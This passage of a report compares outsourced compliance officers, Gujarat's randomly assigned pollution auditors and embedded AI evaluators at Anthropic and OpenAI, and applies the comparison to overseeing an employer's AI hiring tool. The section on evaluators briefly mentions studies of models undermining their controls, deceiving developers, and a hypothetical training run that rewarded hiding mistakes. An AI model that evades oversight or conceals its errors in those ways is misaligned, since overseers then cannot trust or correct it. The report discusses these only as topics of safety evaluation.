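Some generic checklists covered things the firm didn't do. O'Brien and colleagues mention a firm with procedures for checking a particular kind of performance advertising, although it didn't advertise its performance at all. Unneeded procedures are mostly just wasteful. A more serious problem was that generic checklists also omitted risks the firm did have, and some officers knew too little about the business to notice wrong answers on their own questionnaires.

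According to Foley & Lardner's reading of the alert, firms whose officer served numerous advisers generally had more deficiencies. The examiners also worried about the mix of clients. Some providers lacked the resources for their work, "especially given the disparate and dispersed nature" of the firms they served. Eight similar clients in one city may well be easier to serve than four dissimilar clients in four states.

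The SEC has never set a maximum number of clients for an outsourced CCO, and practitioners disagree about what is reasonable. Stacy Sizemore, an outsourced CCO, told Financial Planning that six to eight firms is a good number but was serving 14 at the time, some of them temporarily. The consulting firm Confluence allows its CCOs no more than three. A CCO who works 220 days a year can give 14 clients about 16 days each, or three clients about 73, before counting any help from colleagues. Even 16 days is more than an AI officer on the smallest monthly contract would provide, and far more than an external DPO with 100 clients can.

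Certain officers rarely visited, and when they did, they reviewed few documents and gave little training. The examiners linked this to the officers' "limited visibility and prominence" in the firm and, apparently, limited authority to make people follow the policies. Some seemed unable to get important disclosures changed, including those about the fees clients paid. Rare visits could plausibly weaken an officer's authority, but a firm's indifference to compliance may partly explain both. Such a firm will buy few visits and ignore its officer, so more frequent visits might not achieve much.

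### Whether employees do better

The initiative covered only firms with outside CCOs, so it can't show that in-house CCOs would have done better. SEC examiners later reported some of the same weaknesses in advisers' compliance programmes generally. Mondaq's *SEC's OCIE Publishes Risk Alert Providing Its Observations of Investment Adviser Compliance* describes advisers that kept their CCO from seeing trading exception reports (lists of unusual trades) or agreements with key clients. At others, senior managers limited their contact with the CCO or didn't consult the CCO on compliance matters.

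In-house CCOs are often short of time too. In a 2025 industry survey, 63% of CCOs had more than one role (Investment Adviser Association, *Artificial Intelligence Identified as Top Compliance Concern Among Investment Adviser Firms*, 2025). Infrequent visits are a problem mainly with outsourced CCOs, but a firm can withhold records from any CCO.

### An officer who relied on an email

The SEC's *In the Matter of David I. Osunkwo* (2017) describes an outsourced CCO who accepted management's figures without checking them. David Osunkwo was a principal of Strategic Consulting Advisors, which supplied him as CCO to two affiliated advisers, Aegis Capital and Circle One. In April 2011 he had to file their annual report with the SEC, which included how much money they managed. The chief investment officer emailed him estimates that began with "I believe". For one part of the business, he wrote that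 the amount was "probably higher than $50m" and that he hoped another employee had already given Osunkwo a number.

Osunkwo reported $182 million in assets and 1,289 client accounts. The true amount was about $63 million, and the number of accounts was too high by at least 1,000. With the deadline close, he also named the chief investment officer as the person certifying the report, without asking him. Osunkwo settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $30,000 and accepted a 12-month suspension from the industry.

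He could probably have caught the error by asking for statements from Schwab and Fidelity, two large brokers that hold clients' assets. The email attributed $96 million and 1,179 accounts to them, which was more than the two advisers managed in total. The SEC didn't find that anyone had refused him such records. He therefore failed to use the access he had, and an employee facing the same deadline might have done the same. But the case shows that an officer who passes on what managers say provides little protection, especially if the managers are dishonest. Two principals of the advisers he served pleaded guilty to fraud, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Risks of Outsourcing Compliance*.

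In its brief to the SEC, his firm, Strategic Consulting Advisors (2016), argued that it was only a third-party consultant, that it had never been registered with the SEC and that the advisers' own management was responsible for accurate filings. The SEC broadly agrees with the last point. InvestmentNews' *SEC warns advisers about outsourcing compliance* quotes the 2015 alert as holding each firm "accountable for its own deficiencies". The consultancy also disclosed that it had dissolved in 2012 and that its last bank account had held about $16, so a client could not have recovered its losses from it. Clients of an outsourced AI compliance officer might therefore want to ask about insurance before signing.

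### A board that approved a one-line assurance

In an earlier case, the outside officer's reports gave the board almost no information. The SEC (2013) charged Northern Lights Compliance Services, the CCO of two trusts that together had up to 71 mutual funds, most of them run by different advisers. The trustees had to approve each adviser's compliance programme. The trusts' policies let them either read the adviser's manual or rely on the CCO's summary of the programme's main features and how it addressed the biggest risks.

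The trustees relied mainly on a brief written statement that the manuals were "sufficient and in use" and on the CCO's spoken assurance that they were adequate. Over two years they held 15 meetings and decided on 145 advisory and sub-advisory contracts, or nearly ten per meeting, so they can't have had much time for each. The company paid $50,000. It and the trustees settled without admitting or denying the findings and had to hire an independent compliance consultant.

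This officer had direct access to the board, which many DPOs lack, but gave the board nothing it could question. A quarterly note that the hiring tool "complies with policy" would not help the recruiting company's board either. The board would need to know how many rejections the officer read, who chose them and what was wrong with them.

These two cases don't show how often outsourced CCOs fail. Financial Planning found that relatively few advisers have public disclosures of compliance failures, even among those whose CCO has many clients. But Victoria Olson DeLucia of Confluence, who has worked as an outsourced CCO since 2014, points out that examiners often send a private deficiency letter instead, which the firm has to act on. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that outsourced CCOs rarely fail, much like the absence of conflict fines involving external DPOs.

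### The 2022 proposal and its withdrawal

In October 2022 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required advisers to vet providers of important outsourced services before hiring them and to monitor them afterwards. It withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, including one on conflicts of interest in advisers' use of AI (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda*, 2025). The SEC gave no reason, and would have to issue a new proposal if it wanted to regulate outsourcing by advisers (Tang and Schmieder, *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules*, 2025).

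The older duties remain, so an adviser with a bad outsourced CCO can still breach the compliance rule. But outsiders may now find it harder to see which advisers outsource the role. After the 2015 alert, the SEC began requiring advisers to disclose when a third party paid their CCO, and Financial Planning reports that this disclosure is no longer publicly visible. DeLucia thinks the change may mean the SEC cares less about the structure than about results.

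### What carries over to AI

The alert is weak evidence by research standards. Venable put the number of registered advisers at about 11,000, and the SEC examined nearly 20 of them. The SEC tends to choose examination targets by risk, so these firms may have been worse than average. The alert also uses words like "certain" and "some" instead of giving counts. Even with counts, 20 firms would be too few to support firm conclusions. For example, examiners might find serious problems at three of ten firms that saw their officer often and at seven of ten that rarely did. If contact made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 18% of the time.

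Finance also gives an officer support that AI deployment mostly lacks. The SEC has named ten areas that an adviser's policies should cover where relevant, such as trading, valuation and the safekeeping of clients' assets, so the officer and the examiner work from the same list. Examiners return sooner after a bad examination. A CCO can tell a reluctant manager that the SEC will ask for a document, while an officer overseeing AI will often have only persuasion to rely on.

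The alert's findings about failure apply to AI oversight better than its findings about success. Some outside officers failed even with settled rules and a regulator checking on the firm, so an outside officer overseeing AI with as few visits and as generic a checklist would probably do no better. The officers who succeeded may have done so partly because their clients feared the SEC. An officer with good contact and full access might achieve less at a company that expects no inspection.

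The finding about records applies best to AI oversight, because a sample that the client picks is unreliable in any industry. The finding about checklists probably applies too, since a hiring tool and a customer service chatbot fail in quite different ways. The finding about numerous clients suggests that an officer should have fewer of them, but it doesn't establish a maximum. Physical visits may matter somewhat less, because an AI officer can read a tool's logs from anywhere. But the officer may need to spend an afternoon with the hiring manager to discover rubber-stamping that the logs don't show.

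The law firm Venable suggests keeping the CCO in-house and hiring outside specialists to help. Venable could sell such help itself, but the idea fits the examiners' findings reasonably well, and DeLucia says that even large advisers combine outside officers with their own compliance staff. An employee at the recruiting company who knows little about AI could still notice that a manager has started using the tool for a new purpose, and call the specialist.

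This evidence doesn't show whether outside officers soften their findings to keep clients. Sizemore thinks outsiders bring an independence that is hard to get from employees, but she sells the service. Osunkwo reported to the management of the firms he oversaw. His contracts were for about a year, and the client ended the second one early. The SEC's examiners had no comparison group of officers paid by someone other than the client. Researchers had such a group in an experiment with auditors in India.

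## An Indian experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside monitor who reports bad news about a company may lose it as a client. This pressure is greatest when the company both chooses and pays the monitor. Toffel (2017), in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, adds that such monitors may play down problems because they hope to sell the company other services.

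Measuring how much this distorts reports is hard, because somebody has to find out the truth separately. With pollution, a second person can measure the same chimney again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used such repeat measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They also changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the 473 industrial plants in their study.

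### How plants normally bought an audit

A 1996 court order made Gujarat's more polluting plants submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator. In the original system, the plant picked the firm and paid it directly.

The system had safeguards much like those regulators recommend for DPOs. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently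 weren't taking all the samples, just as an Italian DPO paid a few hundred euros a year couldn't do the whole job.

Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne dust. When the researchers had the dust measured again, 59% did. Of the auditors' dust readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the new measurements. Apparently many auditors made up readings that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

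### New rules for half of the plants

The researchers and the regulator put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges, which could not become these plants' auditors themselves, re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
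- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000 and the rest got 40,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. This also suggests that a company can't ensure honest reports just by hiring an officer of good character.

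The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less certain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules affect the average, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants.

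Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator used its power to act on the violations they reported.

### Payment was only one part of the package

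The plants got the new rules as a package, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that paying auditors from a central pool would be enough to make them honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to take the samples.

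The experiment provides weaker evidence about the individual parts. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution at the assigned plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-measured also became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly. So checking the auditors probably helped somewhat, apart from the change in who paid them.

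Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost plants, auditors and the regulator a total of $1,300 per plant, and that the benefits of lower pollution were worth $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people re-measuring started to collude with the auditors.

### Drivers who avoid strict testing stations

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons for AI audits from other industries, including vehicle emissions testing. In many US states, private garages do this testing, and drivers can choose the garage. Drivers want their cars to pass, while other people breathe most of the exhaust.

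*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that Californian drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Failing one more car a month eventually cost a garage about $98 in monthly inspection revenue. Hubbard's earlier work found that private inspectors' leniency cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Dealers, however, failed newer cars under warranty as often as state inspectors did, presumably because the drivers didn't have to pay for the repairs.

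*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York and found that owners were 11% less likely to return to a garage the next year if it had failed their car. But each additional competitor within about two blocks raised a garage's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which seems too little to worry about.

A study of Chile offers an explanation. The Chilean government decides how many firms may test cars in each local market, and about half of the markets have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that when a competitor entered, an older car's chance of passing at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The effect was largest where the existing station had been a monopoly. Most garages in New York already had rivals, so one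 more made little difference. This is discouraging for AI oversight, because a company can already choose among many firms that supply compliance officers, and removing a few would probably change little.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of utilities and city governments. These in-house inspectors were stricter, passing vehicles about four percentage points less often than garages open to the public, after adjusting for model, age and mileage. The vehicles may still have differed in ways the data didn't capture, such as how hard people drove them. But an in-house inspector has no customer to lose by failing a vehicle, so being an outsider doesn't guarantee independence.

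Selling other services also seems to make auditors more lenient. *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* (Pierce and Toffel, 2013) used millions of car emissions tests to study how a station's other business affects its strictness. Raji and colleagues report that stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. They also cite a study that found no such effect on the quality of expert reports on company takeovers, so the problem may not arise everywhere.

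An outside officer whose firm sells remedial work could exaggerate problems to win more of it. The garages had the same temptation, since they could sell repairs to drivers whose cars failed, but they were still too lenient. Bennett and colleagues explain that a loyal customer's future servicing is worth far more than one repair. The same is probably true of law firms that serve as DPO to their own clients.

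### From a yearly audit to a continuing officer

A Gujarat auditor compares a pollution reading with a legal limit and reports it to a regulator, which can cut off a polluting plant's electricity. An outsourced AI officer makes judgements that are harder to check and usually reports only to the client. If the officer at the recruiting company writes an honest report about bad rejections, the board can ignore it without facing a similar penalty. Changing who pays the officer could therefore make the officer more independent without giving the officer more influence.

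The client's interests also differ. A driver gains almost nothing from failing an emissions test, but the recruiting company would want to know if its tool were leaking data or rejecting its best applicants. It has less reason to want to know that the tool unfairly rejects people the company doesn't miss. In Chile, new competition made stations more lenient about both safety and emissions. Air pollution rose by about 20%, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on traffic accidents. They suggest that drivers notice dangerous faults anyway and repair them or drive more carefully. By analogy, pressure on an AI officer is probably strongest over harms to outsiders, which the company is least likely to fix by itself.

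An AI officer also depends more on people's goodwill than an auditor does. An auditor can take a sample at a plant whose manager dislikes him, but an officer often learns about a new use of a tool because somebody mentions it. Managers might say less to an officer sent by a regulator. In Gujarat, about 70% of plants submitted audits under either set of rules, so random assignment doesn't seem to have made them refuse, but submitting a legally required report is much easier than volunteering information.

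Changing officers frequently would also waste their knowledge of the firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need a long time to learn a client's books. But Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. An assignment of three to five years, the term that DPOs at EU institutions serve, seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody appears to have tested it on officers of this kind.

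### Assigning AI officers and pooling their pay

If 50 employers with AI hiring tools each paid €12,000 a year into a fund run by a regulator, the fund could employ six officers at €80,000 each and have €120,000 left for checking their work and running the scheme. Together, the officers would have about 26 working days a year for each employer. The regulator would assign them at random from those who understand hiring tools.

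An employer in this scheme couldn't dismiss an officer for being honest or for being lazy, so somebody else would have to check the officers' work. If an officer read 300 rejected applications, a second person could reread a random 60 of them in five hours, at five minutes each. That would catch an officer who skims the files, but it wouldn't show whether the officer gives good advice.

The scheme would probably have to be compulsory, since employers with something to hide wouldn't join voluntarily. It also matters who runs the fund, because employers running it together could agree to appoint lenient officers. Copenhagen's DPO office is a public body that already serves many institutions, but it doesn't assign officers at random.

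It may be better to split the job. The company would choose its own officer for advice, and a regulator would assign an auditor to check the hiring tool and the officer's findings once a year. Managers could still confide in someone they trust, while the officer would know that the auditor might reread the files. The company would have to spend time explaining its systems to two people. But this arrangement fits the evidence better, since the Gujarat experiment was about inspection and didn't test whether an assigned adviser can be useful.

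Without any new law, the recruiting company's board could choose the officer, fix the fee for three years and pay it from the board's own budget. The head of personnel would then have no say over the officer's income. This would protect the officer from the department that uses the tool, but not from a board that would rather not hear about problems with it.

### Rules in India and for AI

Gujarat changed its audit system after the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's 2015 guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a fee set in advance.

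India's national rules are less clear. One rule in Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment, but another lets auditors accept assignments from project owners. Only government-assigned auditors get an explicit right to enter the premises and take samples. The rules forbid auditors to check their own earlier work but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. If owners can in practice pick and pay their auditors, much of the old problem will probably return.

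No AI law appears to assign overseers or pay them from a common pool. In 2022 Raji and colleagues found that the proposed EU law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, treated auditors as independent even if the platform chose and paid them. A New York City measure on automated hiring tools called for an independent auditor but didn't specify who should select one. Raji and colleagues also describe how HireVue, which sells such tools, commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled the scope and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

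Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors, so such a board would resemble Gujarat's re-measurement more than its random assignment. It may still help, because they cite a study in which auditors the US board could inspect did better audits than auditors it couldn't inspect.

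## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. These evaluators check companies that build AI models, whereas the recruiting company's officer would check how one employer uses a tool. But the evaluators get much closer to the systems and staff than most outsiders do, and one group has already published findings.

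Outside evaluators previously saw much less. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such a test comes too late to catch harm the model does while only the developer's staff are using it, and it doesn't cover the developer's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring reaches every use of the model. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had an interest in making this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is still a good one, and it applies to hiring tools too. A supplier can test its tool carefully before selling it and still not learn that a manager at the customer only glances at the red scores.

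### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now gives employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 15 October 2026). The team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

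METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports from outside the company. For the first review, in October 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later one, it saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report.

The next assessment was much bigger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They spent nearly 140 working days in total studying only how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An outsourced AI officer who comes for one day a month would need more than eleven years to work as many days.

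### Four assessors at OpenAI

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company, each on its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

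The fourth assessor, Transluce, is a nonprofit research lab that will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail, but they are largely untested because Transluce's staff were due to start in early December.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
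| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Who pays | No payment from Anthropic for the August–October work, but free use of its models | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
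| What they may publish | Their own conclusions, without a veto but subject to narrow redactions | Their own report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw the access | The pilot ends after six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four assessments, which OpenAI arranged voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

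Transluce will be able to examine at least one internal-only model, but because of the restriction on such models, its public report won't disclose any serious problem it finds there. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will learn of the problem because it receives the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, while many DPOs have no way to raise disputes at the top of their organizations.

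Apollo has accepted a different limit. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that one training run accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Before publishing this, Apollo would have to find the records or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against rumors, but it also gives the company some control over which employee statements Apollo can publish.

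### METR's verdict on a risk report

An early test of how frank such evaluators are came five days after Anthropic's announcement. In its August risk report, Anthropic had argued that as of July there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. On that reasoning, the low risk estimate may not hold once Anthropic builds a more capable model.

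METR wrote this frank review on worse terms than it has now, so the new access doesn't explain its frankness. Jurkovic and colleagues started before the announcement, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. This is encouraging, but it is only one review, and if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher one, outsiders might never have heard of it.

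The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't judge how much weaker, because they can't see the examples.

Something similar happened with the same report's discussion of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor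 of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but it would have left most readers less concerned than METR was. Both cases give the recruiting company's officer good reason to ask for the original files rather than accept the personnel department's summary.

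Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the October criticism, but it responded more to an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. METR published this review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. The exchange shows that METR influenced the report, but not that it has changed how Anthropic trains or releases a model.

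### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a longer study from the same research as the speed-up review. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

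For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems to allow more than the narrow redactions described in its announcement. METR began the study two months before that announcement, so somewhat different terms may have applied.

The missing evidence matters more because the conclusion is so uncertain. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret it differently, but outsiders can't check because they can't see it.

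Cotra (2026) had raised this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing is premature because there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. In Gujarat, a second person could measure the dust from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluators of advanced AI have no such limit. The public therefore has to rely on their judgement unless the evidence is public too.

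An outsourced AI officer can usually avoid this difficulty with the client's board, which is entitled to see the company's records. The recruiting company's board could read the 300 rejected applications itself if it doubted the officer's conclusions. The rejected applicants wouldn't have that access, and they normally wouldn't see the officer's report either.

### Who can send the evaluators home

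Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. METR comes fairly close to meeting these. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to work without a fee from Anthropic. The Gujarat experiment suggests that financial independence should help, but the plants in that experiment also didn't choose their auditors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators.

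In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. One reason is that METR, by its own disclosure, has some staff with strong social ties to employees of AI companies and works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. The ties are a fair concern, though they may be hard to avoid in such a small field, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that they haven't stopped it from speaking out.

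Gyges's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiner. Ending METR's access would at least be embarrassing, since Anthropic has announced the arrangement publicly and journalists would ask why it had stopped. If the recruiting company lets its AI officer's contract expire after a critical report, probably nobody outside the company will notice.

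Some of OpenAI's assessors have other ties to the company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing methods meant to stop models from scheming, so it may now have to judge safeguards it helped to improve. The same problem arises when an external data protection officer writes an impact assessment and then checks it.

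METR works for two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes it less dependent on either, but it has to keep each company's secrets from the other. A data protection officer with two competing clients is in the same position, though few learn secrets as valuable to a competitor.

### In-house, mixed and outsourced audit teams

A developer could also check itself through internal audit, which tests whether the organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board. Internal audit is standard in banks and listed companies. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three ways of staffing it. The company can employ the whole team, hire an outside provider to do nearly everything, or combine the two. In the combined version, which they call co-sourcing, a chief audit executive employed by the company is responsible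 for the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for particular audits.

They rate the risks of each as follows:

| Risk | In-house | Mixed | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little independence or credibility | Medium | Low | Low |
| Too little expertise or knowledge of the company | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Exposure of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

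Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed team for developers, and rate it best or equal best on everything except security. Their ratings are judgements based on auditing standards and earlier research, and they didn't test any of the three at an AI company.

Gomez and colleagues rate outsourced teams as low risk on independence, though they warn that an outside provider may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting or software. The low rating looks too generous. It rests partly on surveys in which people trusted outside assurance more, but those surveys measure perceived independence. Gujarat's auditors were also outsiders, and many of their readings were false.

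Gomez and colleagues give Monzo, a British bank, as an example of a company changing its approach. It outsourced internal audit completely in 2018, later moved to a mixed team and by 2024 did most of the work in-house. They use this to show that a young company can set up outsourced audit quickly and change it as its needs change. They don't report whether Monzo's audits improved. Monzo also grew into a large bank that could keep a full audit team busy, whereas an employer with one hiring tool may never have enough work for a full-time AI officer.

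Such an employer could still copy the mixed version on a small scale. An employee would keep the list of AI systems, hear about changes and make sure that managers act on the officer's findings. The outside officer would supply technical knowledge and test the decisions. The law firm Venable suggested a similar arrangement for compliance officers at investment advisers. The employee shouldn't be the hiring manager, because she would then decide what the officer hears about her own work.

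Security is a more serious objection to outsourcing at a developer than at a deployer. A stolen copy of an advanced model could be dangerous, and attackers target evaluators too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other they probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk because less information has to leave the building. The recruiting company's files are less dangerous but still confidential, so its officer could read applications on the company's system instead of taking copies away.

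Gomez and colleagues also consider how quickly an audit goes out of date. An annual review may be enough for reporting lines, which change slowly. Findings about a model's behaviour can go out of date much sooner, and Gomez and colleagues suggest extra reviews after an incident or an unexpected change. For the recruiting company, that would mean checking once a year whether the officer can still reach the board, but retesting the hiring tool whenever the supplier updates it.

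### A public evaluator and a private officer

METR, Apollo and Transluce publish under their own names, and other researchers read their work closely. If METR called a model safe and the model then caused a disaster, METR would lose much of the trust that makes its reviews worth having, so it has a reason to be careful even when a company would prefer good news. An outsourced AI officer usually reports only to the client. If the officer overlooks a hundred unfair rejections, future clients are unlikely to hear about it, and are more likely to hear from an existing client that the officer was easy to work with.

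Secrecy has some advantages. A hiring manager may admit to an officer that she doesn't read the red applications, but she would probably keep quiet if a public report might quote her. An officer can also raise a problem early, before gathering enough evidence to defend it in public. But secrecy only helps if somebody at the company wants to fix the problem.

The evaluators' reports won't replace the officer's work either. They mostly concern extreme dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and don't cover whether a particular employer's tool marks down applicants with career gaps. Even a developer with excellent outside evaluators can't know how thousands of customers use its models, so deployers' duties need separate attention.

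The recruiting company can easily adopt one of Transluce's terms. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An AI officer could include the same information in every report to the board. If the personnel department refused to hand over the rejected applications, the directors would see that refusal next to the officer's conclusion that the hiring tool seemed to work well. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The directors would likewise have to act on the officer's report by insisting on getting the files.

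## Outsourced AI officers under current rules, with a worked example

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, doesn't require companies that use AI to appoint an AI officer. Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, points out that the Act prescribes what a company must do but not who within it must do the work. The recruiting company can therefore give the work to an employee, an outside firm or both, though some duties are much easier to outsource than others.

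### What the AI Act requires of deployers

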